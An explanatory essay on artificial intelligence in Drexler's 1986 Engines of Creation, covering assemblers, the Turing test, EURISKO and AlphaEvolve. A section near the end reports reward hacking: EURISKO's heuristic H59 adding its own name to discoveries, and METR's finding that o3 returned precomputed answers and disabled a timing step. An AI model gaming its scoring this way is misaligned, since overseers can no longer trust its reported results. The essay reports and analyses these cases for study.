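# Artificial Intelligence in Engines of Creation, the 1986 Book That Launched Molecular Nanotechnology

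## What was the 1986 book, and why did it discuss AI?

*Engines of Creation: The Coming Era of Nanotechnology* is a popular-science book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler that Doubleday published in 1986. Its main subject is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build objects by precisely placing atoms and molecules. Drexler expected this ability to remake manufacturing, medicine, computing and warfare within ten to fifty years. He also gave a whole chapter to thinking machines, because the usefulness of a machine that can build almost anything depends on the designs it is given, and he expected software to produce more and more of them.

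Drexler had published the technical proposal five years before the book, in *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), a four-page article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He started from proteins, the chain-like molecules that do much of the mechanical and chemical work in living cells. A protein's abilities depend on how its chain folds, and chemists in 1981 could not predict the folded shape from the chain's sequence. Drexler thought engineers could get around this problem because, unlike chemists trying to understand every natural protein, they needed only some proteins that fold predictably and had an enormous range to choose from. A chain of 1,000 amino acids (the links, which come in twenty kinds) allows about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences. Even if only one sequence in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, some 10⁶⁰⁰ usable designs would remain. Engineers would still have to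 find them, and for that Drexler relied on better computer simulation and a slowly growing stock of designs that worked.

He wrote the article at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the book had ties to MIT too. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who taught there, wrote the foreword. He called Drexler's thinking "technically sound", imagined engineers assembling trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines, and compared the likely effect of AI on human thought with that of only two earlier inventions, language and writing. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, recalled that the members of MIT's Nanotechnology Study Group were computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. So the interest in AI probably came partly from the people drawn to Drexler's ideas and partly from his argument.

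### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler's central device, the assembler, can be pictured as a more versatile ribosome. Ribosomes are found in every living cell and build proteins from instructions copied from genes into strands of RNA. A ribosome moves along a strand, adding the amino acids it specifies one at a time to a growing chain. Given different RNA, the same ribosome makes a different protein. Drexler compares the ribosome to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of a punched paper tape.

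But a ribosome handles only amino acids and can attach them only to the end of a chain. An assembler would hold many kinds of reactive molecule at the tip of a tiny arm and place each one at a chosen spot on a solid object, where it would bond. Drexler expected engineers to make protein machines of this kind first and then use them to build assemblers from tougher materials. These assemblers could work in acid or in a vacuum and produce metal, ceramic or diamond. He concluded that they could build almost anything that natural law allows, including more assemblers.

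One objection to assemblers is that evolution would have produced them if they were possible and useful. Drexler answers that evolution moves by small changes and cannot shut down a working cell to refit it. In the 1981 article he had pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that nerves are faster than wires and that the wheel is useless. His reply is fair, but it only removes a reason for doubt and does not show that a general-purpose machine would work.

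An assembler system that can build another is a replicator, the word that the zoologist Richard Dawkins uses for anything that gives rise to copies of itself. Potatoes do this with soil, water, air and sunlight, and MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives that as the reason such intricate molecular machinery sells for less than a dollar a pound. Drexler estimated how long an artificial replicator would need. He counted several arms at about a million atoms each, a tape reader and chemical processors of similar complexity, and a simple mechanical computer at roughly 100 million atoms, which came to less than 150 million. He then assumed a billion atoms to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second the system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. Ten hours hold 36 such periods, and 36 doublings turn one replicator into more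 than 68 billion. ("Gray goo", the book's name for replicators that spread until they destroy the biosphere, starts from this arithmetic.)

The assembler's working speed is the weak point in Drexler's argument. He defends it by noting that a fast enzyme, a protein that drives a chemical reaction, can process almost a million molecules per second. But an enzyme repeats one reaction on molecules that drift into it, while an assembler would have to perform many different reactions in the right order and places.

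### Where AI enters

The book has fifteen chapters in three parts. In Part I, "The Foundations of Foresight", Drexler introduces assemblers and asks how anyone can reason about technology that does not yet exist. Part II, "Profiles of the Possible", ranges from cheap manufacturing through space travel and medicine to the limits of growth. Part III, "Dangers and Hopes", covers weapons and accidents, strategies for survival, and better institutions for settling disputes about facts.

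AI has its own chapter in Part II, "Thinking Machines" (chapter 5). Drexler returns to AI in Part III. In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", he calls AI and replicators basic threats to life, and in chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival", he discusses how people might manage both. The endnotes give some supporting detail, for example for his claim that a structure similar to the brain would fit in less than a cubic centimetre.

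Drexler discussed AI and molecular nanotechnology together because he thought each would speed the other. Assemblers would shrink computers. In the 1981 article, he had supposed that a cube a tenth of a micrometre on each side could hold one switching element, which gives 10¹⁵ elements per cubic centimetre. Better computers and design software would in turn help engineers develop assemblers and then decide what to make with them. The Foresight Institute gives much the same explanation in *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*: people who can put atoms where they want them also need to know which arrangements would be useful. Drexler co-founded the institute when the book came out, so this is close to an authorised reading. Carried far enough, the combination leads to what later writers call superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks.

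### One process behind genes, designs and minds

The deeper connection between nanotechnology and AI is a theory of change that Drexler sets out in chapter 2 and applies to almost everything afterwards. He argues that order arises when things vary and a test removes the failures.

His cleanest example involves nothing alive. The biochemist Sol Spiegelman put strands of RNA in a test tube with a viral protein that copies RNA. The protein made occasional mistakes, some of the resulting variants copied faster than others, and the fastest crowded out the rest. Whatever strand the experimenter started with, the same kind of molecule won, 220 units long. When the tube also contained an enzyme that cuts RNA, the winners were strands that folded to shield their weak points, even though this slowed their copying. An observer could say that these molecules "wanted" to avoid attack and would predict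 the right outcome, although molecules have no desires.

Drexler then extends the argument to engineering, ideas, companies and science. Engineers propose a design, test it by calculation, criticise it and try again. He quotes Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, who described design as generating alternatives and testing them against constraints. Ideas change as they spread, and people repeat some and drop others. Dawkins had named such units of imitation "memes". Companies try out practices and keep the ones that work. Drexler describes science as a set of standards for rejecting bad ideas, and says the standards themselves have changed through the same kind of selection.

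Chapter 5 extends the series to minds. Some bacteria swim in a straight line while conditions improve and tumble in a new direction when conditions worsen. A flatworm in a T-shaped maze tries left and right and gradually forms the habit of taking the rewarded turn. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested, an animal with an internal model of the world can do its trial and error in imagination, which is safer. People also revise their models, then their standards for judging models, and eventually their goals. Drexler adds Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of communicating and competing agencies, each made of simpler agents. He says intelligent machines become less startling if intelligence is this sort of process. He saw a beginning in EURISKO, a program that altered and selected its own rules of thumb.

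This argument works well against the opponent Drexler had in view, who thinks that a mind must consist of some special substance no machine could contain. It is much weaker as a forecast, because engineers can't infer how much searching they have left from the fact that blind variation produced brains over billions of years. Variation also means different things along the series, since miscopied RNA changes more or less at random, while engineers draw on everything they know when they propose a new design. Drexler recognizes at least some of this. He grants that engineers often vary their designs deliberately, and he writes that genuine AI "will require new science", which in his view puts it beyond firm projection. He claims more confidence about assemblers, which he thinks need only engineering.

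### AI around 1986

The AI that Drexler could point to was mostly expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge, often as if-then rules, and apply it to particular cases. MYCIN was designed to help diagnose and treat infections. Drexler cites the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which reported that MYCIN and another medical program, CASNET, had performed at the level of human experts in experimental evaluations. PROSPECTOR, which advised on mineral exploration, had located a molybdenum deposit worth millions of dollars in Washington state.

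These programs worked only within narrow limits, and Drexler describes most of what was then called AI as a "crude distillate of the skills of experts" that neither thought nor learned. He opens the chapter with a passage from *Business Week* about machines that reason and make judgments, then remarks that it shows only that some people had become comfortable calling computers intelligent.

The money impressed Drexler more. In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million programme to develop advanced AI hardware and software, aiming for a billion logical inferences per second. The US Department of Defense followed in October 1983 with its five-year, $600 million Strategic Computing Program, which sought machines that could see, reason, understand speech and help manage battles. The American plan was larger per year, at $120 million against $85 million. Moscow's Academy of Science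 announced a $100 million effort in 1984. Drexler saw these budgets as signs of a race that no single country could stop by dropping out.

The budgets reflected ambition more than progress. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of the American programme from 1983 to 1993, includes a chapter on the programme's "disappearance". Drexler had at least allowed for slow progress, saying that the decisive breakthroughs were years away and giving no date for them.

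### Reception, and the dispute over assemblers

Early readers noticed the pairing of AI with molecular machinery. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) reviewed the book for *Technology Review*. In October 1987 Richard Mansfield, editorial director of the home-computer magazine *COMPUTE!*, introduced it in the magazine's *Editor's Notes* by describing the "genie machine", Drexler's name for an AI system with assemblers at its command. Mansfield found the case compelling and concluded gloomily that the first replicators could make human muscle and mind irrelevant.

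The futurist Richard Slaughter, in a review hosted by Foresight International, praised Drexler for trying to regulate a technology before it existed, but criticised the repeated claim that the technology was inevitable. Once readers accept that claim, he argued, they can discuss only how to guide the technology, not whether anyone needs such destabilising machines. He also thought the Foresight Institute could not both promote nanotechnology and judge it impartially.

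Chemists had more basic objections, which Garfinkel collected at MIT for *Whole Earth Review* in 1990. Robert Silby, a professor of chemistry, said that Drexler treated molecules as rigid mechanical parts, although they vibrate and bend. Garfinkel added that a lone atom would stick to the arm that picked it up, and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Proteins do move molecular fragments, but each protein bonds with only one or two specific kinds. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, saw impossible structures in Drexler's drawings of a molecular computer, though he also thought the enthusiasts were helping chemistry by making it glamorous.

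Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not handle single atoms. They would position reactive molecules to within a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece. He admitted that his own wording had sometimes suggested otherwise. His answer on vibration, taken from the book, was that cells copy DNA at ordinary temperatures with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because they check and correct the copy. That seems a strong answer to the claim that heat must prevent molecular machines from working. It is weaker support for the assembler's versatility, where the chemists' doubts were most persuasive, because the cell's machines are specialists.

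The argument turned bitter after 2000. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around the atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler (2001) argued the opposite in the same issue, in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed letters between the two. Drexler (2006), giving his own side of the dispute in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, claims that Smalley refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. He also complains that the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, kept molecular manufacturing off its agenda while funding research on particles and coatings.

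The same edition reports an outside review from 2006, in which a National Research Council committee examined Drexler's technical work. The committee found that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments. Drexler counted the review as a milestone. The committee took the subject seriously but stopped well short of endorsing it.

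By then Drexler had given up the design that most people remembered, swarms of self-copying assemblers. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, replaced them with desktop-size factories, which he considered simpler and more efficient. The first stage of his 1981 plan has gone better. In the 2006 edition of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that designing and making a new protein now took only weeks.

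No general-purpose assembler is known to exist, though the evidence cited here is about ten years old. In 1996 the Foresight Institute established a $250,000 prize for the first team to demonstrate a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. The institute's history of the field, which includes the October 2016 awards, lists the prize as unclaimed. Drexler's ten-to-fifty-year range ends in 2036.

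## What kinds of thinking machine did it expect?

Drexler sets no date for thinking machines. In chapter 5 he divides AI research into technical AI and social AI, and he expects technical AI to matter more. Technical AI adapts machines to the physical world and leads toward automated science and automated engineering, meaning software that generates, tests and improves designs with little or no human help. Social AI adapts machines to human minds and leads toward machines that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text with both. Drexler thinks social AI will be valuable, since everyone can use good advice, but he expects technical AI to do much more to speed up other technology, including the work on assemblers.

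Drexler also thought that an advanced engineering system might be easier to build than a machine that passes the Turing test, because the latter must mimic *human* knowledge and intelligence. A conversational program must know roughly what a person would know and make the mistakes a person would make, while an engineering program can reason about a bridge in any way that produces a sound one. Drexler borrowed a question from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950: might machines do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do? He expected some writers and politicians to deny that machines were intelligent until one could hold a conversation, while engineers would recognise intelligence in other forms.

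### Why he thought machines could think

Drexler opens Chapter 5 by asking whether artificial intelligence is as impossible as flying to the Moon. He answers with his account of variation and selection. If that process made minds out of ordinary matter without foresight, he sees no reason why people could never build one.

This argument shows only that some machine could think. A critic can accept everything Drexler says about evolution and still doubt that a digital computer running a program could think. The best-known critic of this kind was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. Drexler answers him in an endnote, with an argument that depends on a second way of building a mind.

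### Copying the brain, and the reply to Dreyfus

The second way is to copy the brain's neural structure without understanding how it thinks. Engineers would learn how nerve cells respond to one another, build devices that respond the same way, and connect them in the pattern found in a brain. A clerk can copy a letter accurately in a language he cannot read, and the scheme relies on the same sort of ignorance. Assemblers would provide both the instruments for studying the cells and the tiny hardware for imitating them. (Drexler also estimated that the copy would run about a million times faster than the original.)

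Dreyfus disputed the idea that thinking consists of following formal rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of the book that Drexler was answering, he says that whether the *brain* works like a digital computer is a question for neurophysiology, and that the evidence is against it. Whether the *mind* does is harder to settle, because psychologists who think so must describe some level of functioning above the physics and chemistry. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that a program of formal rules exists for the way people process what they sense. Such a program would need an enormously complex set of rules, which nobody had been able to find, and the brain appeared to work more like an analogue computer, with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols.

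Drexler calls Dreyfus's book loosely reasoned, but his reply would hold even if Dreyfus were right. He says that automated engineering does not need what Dreyfus would count as genuine intelligence. He also says that neural simulation copies mental processes at a level where the philosophical arguments do not apply.

The second reply is better. A program that simulates neurons contains rules for how cells behave but no rules for how to think, just as a weather model contains rules for air but none for storms. If nerve cells work with continuous quantities, a digital machine can approximate them, and the remaining question is how fine the approximation has to be. Dreyfus could even have welcomed a successful copy, since it would not show that the mind had been following a program.

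The first reply assumes that engineering is easier to reduce to formal procedures than conversation is. That's plausible for checking whether a beam will hold, but much less clear for deciding which problem is worth solving or what the customer will accept. If Dreyfus was right that human skill is hard to capture in formal rules, the same is probably true of some of an engineer's skill.

The two routes in chapter 5 resemble an existing split in the field. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor, describe one faction that saw the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols and another that saw it as a medium for modelling the brain. The first took problem solving as its paradigm of intelligence and used logic, while the second started from learning and used statistics. Drexler's plan to simulate neurons is an extreme version of the second approach, because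 he wanted to reproduce a particular brain-like structure and not just imitate its general style.

### Is "genuine AI will arrive" a forecast he was entitled to make?

In chapter 3, Drexler argues that nobody can predict the content of future science, because that would mean already knowing what people have yet to discover. Engineers, however, can use known laws to work out what a device would do. His example is the Voyager spacecraft. Scientists predicted the quality of its pictures of Saturn's rings while the cameras were still ideas and drawings, but they could not predict what the pictures would show.

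Drexler thought that AI needed new science and assemblers did not, so under this rule he put only AI "beyond firm projection". Yet in chapter 5 he also insisted that "genuine AI will arrive" and told readers that leaving it out of their expectations would be a fantasy.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other. Drexler does not claim to know what the missing science will reveal, and someone can expect a cure for a disease without knowing the cure. But that expectation is an ordinary bet on research, and "will" is a strong word for it. Drexler needs more support for the bet than the existence of brains. The neural route is the obvious candidate because it requires a large amount of copying instead of an unknown theory of thought.

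I would expect that to close part of the gap and leave the rest open.

Researchers copying the brain would still have to find out which details of a nerve cell matter. The job is manageable if only the timing of the cell's signals matters, but far bigger if slow chemical changes inside it matter too, and only experiments can tell. That would take new science, though probably less than a full theory of intelligence would, and researchers could check their progress by comparing each device with living tissue. The neural route also relies on assemblers, so every doubt about assemblers applies to it. By Drexler's own standards, this route makes AI reasonable to prepare for, but whether and when AI would arrive remains uncertain.

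Copying the brain also fits poorly with Drexler's expectation that automated engineers would come before machines that pass the Turing test. A faithful copy of a human brain, once it had learned what people learn, should be able to both converse and design like a person, so this route would have produced a machine that passes the Turing test no later than an automated engineer.

### Testing the order of arrival

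In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a woman and with a man told to impersonate her (*Who are you?*, 2026). The machine takes the man's place. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* warns that this was a separate prediction, not the threshold for passing the test.

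*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first strong evidence that a machine had passed the three-party version. The study tested large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the peer-reviewed results. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

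The researchers gave some models only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

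| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another study with fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

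Other researchers got different results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which set no time limit, the older GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player test. Segersven and Henttonen also set no limit in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English. Their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model met their standard for passing. But with so few games, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

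Drexler's expected order therefore looks wrong for the Turing test as researchers usually run it. In 2025, when interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over real people as the human, no software could carry engineering projects in general from a stated need to a proven design without human help. His order could still hold under a stricter test. He did not say how long the conversation should last or who should judge it, and a panel of experts with several days to ask questions would be much harder to fool than a Prolific worker with five minutes.

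### What the result does to the distinction

Drexler was right that imitating people is a separate skill. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with the persona as without it, yet its success rate doubled. Part of the skill is hiding knowledge, since interrogators often recognised the real person by something that person did not know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are less able to work this out, because the model wrote its own role instructions from the description given to participants, and the researchers added only a rule about answer length.

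His mistake was to treat that skill as an addition to the intelligence an engineer needs. A machine in the Turing test only has to match an ordinary person, and most people cannot design a turbine. Interrogators don't usually ask for one either. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Segersven and Henttonen report that Finnish judges who relied on style of language were wrong more often than right, partly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

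Drexler imagined mimicry as extra work for programmers who had already built an intelligent machine. Language models start from human writing, so they learn to imitate early and gain much of their technical knowledge that way. They belong to the learning and statistics side of the old split, but Chapter 5 has no clear place for this route, which required neither copying a brain nor first completing a theory of thought.

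The terms "technical AI" and "social AI" still describe two kinds of ability, and a system can be much better at one than the other. They are less useful for sorting machines into two kinds, because the same language model can play a slangy introvert and write computer code. Social ability is itself uneven. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

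## How would software take over engineering design?

Drexler expected software to take over engineering design gradually, with each generation of tools doing more of the engineer's work. In chapter 5 he starts with programs that engineers already used in 1986. Drafting programs made drawings easy to change but left every decision to the engineer. Simulation programs calculated how a design would behave, for example how far a part would bend under a load, so engineers could reject bad designs before building them.

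Silicon compilers went further by translating a description of what a chip should do into a layout, the pattern of wires and treated silicon that the factory has to print. Ordinary compilers similarly translate human-readable programs into instructions for a processor. David Johannsen wrote an early silicon compiler, Bristle Blocks, at Caltech in the late 1970s. The method works because chip designers limit themselves to standard blocks and fixed rules, such as how close two wires may run. Early on, the resulting chip was often larger or slower than one a patient expert could have drawn. Manufacturers accepted this as laying out chips by hand became impractical, and nobody now does it for chips with billions of transistors.

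But someone still has to write the specification. Drexler's next step was a system that would propose its own designs. The engineer would enter goals and rough sketches, and the software would refine them, test them and display alternatives with explanations. As the software improved, engineers would state broader goals and spend more time choosing among good answers. Eventually it would produce bold new designs with no human help. Drexler's main evidence that a program could propose designs as well as test them was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University.

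### How EURISKO worked

EURISKO ran on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes how the program stored all its information as records with labelled slots. For example, the record for a weapon in a war game had slots for its type, its chance of hitting and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The heuristics were also stored as records, so one heuristic could examine and change another just as it could change a weapon's record.

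EURISKO worked in three nested loops. It chose a broad topic such as games or number theory, then took the most promising task from that topic's list, then applied whichever heuristics seemed relevant to the task. The heuristics could create new concepts, evaluate existing ones or add tasks to the list. The program then recorded what had succeeded and how much computing time it had used.

Lenat gives an example of how EURISKO revised its own heuristics. One heuristic recommended generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Another, H12, had often succeeded, so the program generalised it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version passed its first relevance check far more often but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's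 conditions. It gave these only a limited chance of being followed while it tracked their results. The heuristic against replacing "and" with "or" survived, along with a variant of one of the others.

Getting this far took Lenat about six years. His previous program, AM, had made up mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. When Lenat first tried altering heuristics in the same way, the results were nearly always useless. He eventually blamed the way he had written them, in large blocks of code that a blind change usually breaks. He split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce sensible variants.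 Much of EURISKO's apparent creativity therefore depended on a notation that Lenat had worked out largely by hand.

### The Traveller tournaments

The example that impressed Drexler was a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about weapons, armour, fuel and cost. Lenat thought the battles were tactically trivial and that the better fleet would usually win. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten settings each, which gives some 10⁵⁰ possible ships, more than any computer could check, even before they are combined into fleets.

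Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave EURISKO a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, discarded illegal designs and simulated battles that took 2 to 30 minutes each. It made changes at random at first, then compared winners with losers and wrote rules to guide later changes. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* likens this to natural selection and gives the example of energy guns, whose value fell once simulations showed how cheaply a ship could carry enough armour to stop them.

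The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. Nearly everyone else at the 1981 tournament brought about twenty large ships, each with one very large gun. In a typical first exchange the opponent lost 5 ships and EURISKO lost 15, which left 15 ships against EURISKO's 81. Few opponents continued much longer. The fleet also included a tiny craft that no normal weapon could hit, an idea from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round. In the final, Lenat explained that this craft could hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary, and after some calculation his opponent surrendered.

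The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with very fast ships that had no armour. According to Drexler, they then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg give a similar account on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Lenat submitted his own paper to the journal in August 1982, when he was still looking forward to the next contest.

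Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, figures that Drexler repeats. The runs took 1,300 hours of computing time. Every twelve hours or so, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone. The split is Lenat's impression, since nobody ran EURISKO without him for comparison. It fits the partnership between engineer and machine that Drexler expected in the near term, but is little evidence about the later stage, when the engineer is no longer involved.

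The kind of discovery EURISKO made matters more for Drexler's argument than the split. Lenat says EURISKO found loopholes in the rules and learned little about naval design. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough.

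That was fine for Lenat, who aimed to win under the rules as written. Drexler, however, extrapolates from the fleets to software that will someday evolve passenger aircraft in the same way, and an aircraft has to fly in real air. If the simulator contains an error that makes some odd wing look excellent, a thorough search is likely to find that wing, and a more thorough search is likelier still. A human designer who copies last year's wing never encounters the error. So better automated design needs better simulators, and Drexler's aircraft forecast depends on both.

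### The heuristic that took credit

One of EURISKO's heuristics also exploited a loophole in the program's bookkeeping. H59, among the first heuristics EURISKO created, soon reached nearly the highest possible worth, 999. (In Drexler's retelling, it reached the highest.) Lenat was excited but could not at first see what made it so good. When he watched it run, he saw that whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

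EURISKO kept and used heuristics according to their scores, which depended partly on who had discovered what, and the list of discoverers could be edited. A rule that edited the list was bound to do well if it ever appeared. H59 was such a rule, and nothing in it resembled a wish for credit. Lenat found such rules hard to stop because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

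AI researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that METR needed to time the result. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of AI research tasks.

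Both systems had access to their own scoring mechanism, but they differed greatly in what they could represent. H59 was a piece of code that happened to score well. EURISKO did keep models of its users, including which tasks they would like to see worked on, but Lenat says there was not much in them yet, and he describes nothing in them about what counted as an honest discovery. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The modern case is more troubling because o3 had the information it needed to avoid cheating and cheated anyway.

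Lenat's remedy is still sound engineering, and anyone who scores AI systems today should keep the scoring code out of the systems' reach. But it only prevents tampering. Protecting the code would have stopped H59 but not the ship with 101 people on board, which was a legal design that won its battles fairly. To catch that kind of loophole, an engineer has to notice that the rules themselves are wrong.

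### Why EURISKO stalled

Outside games, EURISKO's results were mixed. It did best on three-dimensional microchips. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982), in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, report that three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules. One small device computed two logical functions at once, and copies could be stacked to fill a block of material. The search took about ten times as much computing as the fleets did, and roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. People also steered the search. James Gibbons, the team's electronics expert, decided early on that the program was working in too much detail, and the team moved it to a coarser level.

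In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great minds had already exhausted the field, though he also thought he might have organised the mathematics badly. EURISKO's attempts to improve itself were even less successful. Lenat had stored its main control loop as ordinary records so that the program could improve it, but he admits that this "has always resulted in bugs".

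Another limit, according to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, was that someone had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for every new field. This led Lenat to Cyc, a project to write down an enormous amount of everyday knowledge by hand, which he worked on for the rest of his career.

EURISKO then became something of a legend, partly because hardly anyone could examine it. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post on LessWrong, complained that Lenat had never released the code despite requests, and that a programmer could read his introductory paper and still not know what the main loop looked like. The code turned up in late 2023, after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for file names printed in Lenat's doctoral thesis and finding them in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files had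 been behind a password while he was alive. A programmer called seveno4 has since published a version, in *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it on a revived form of the original Lisp system. Outsiders can now study the mechanism directly, but repeating the Traveller runs without Lenat's daily pruning would be much more informative. White_Flame mentions no such test.

EURISKO had its largest influence on AI safety in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued on Hanson's blog about how suddenly AI might advance. One post, *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008), suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. A reader asked why that would be true a quarter of a century later. The question was awkward for anyone who thinks each self-improvement makes the next one easier, because EURISKO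 could revise its own rules and had still stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities. Its changes were mostly blind or the product of simple rules, so each round of improvement did too little to help the next.

Hanson preferred Lenat's explanation. In "I Heart Cyc", part of the collected debate by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues, he defended the view that AI researchers overrate clever architecture and that a program's abilities are limited until it knows a great many things. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's time.

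The two explanations are closer than they sounded, since "insight" is also a kind of knowledge, but they differ on whether a mind gets it from better principles or from a large stock of facts. The later success of language models supports Hanson's view that a large stock matters, although those models learned theirs from text, while Cyc's developers typed theirs in.

### Proposing and testing today

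AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is built much like EURISKO but gets its ideas from language models, a far better source. A user supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. The language models read some of the best versions so far and suggest changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version and keeps the promising ones for the next round.

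Random edits to a long program nearly always break it, a problem that delayed Lenat for years. The language models solve this problem because they are trained on vast amounts of human-written code, so they usually produce edits that make sense, and nobody has to enter 146 concepts first.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. The company also reported that AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, the sort of work Drexler had in mind when he cited EURISKO's electronic devices.

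These results are stronger evidence for automated engineering than the Traveller victories, because a matrix method is either correct or not and Google could measure the computing time it saved. They also come from problems that a program can score quickly and reliably. Lenat set the same condition in 1983, writing that a discovery program must be able to simulate experiments or carry them out. Most engineering problems can't be scored this way. A program can measure a bridge's weight, but the town may have requirements that nobody thought to write down.

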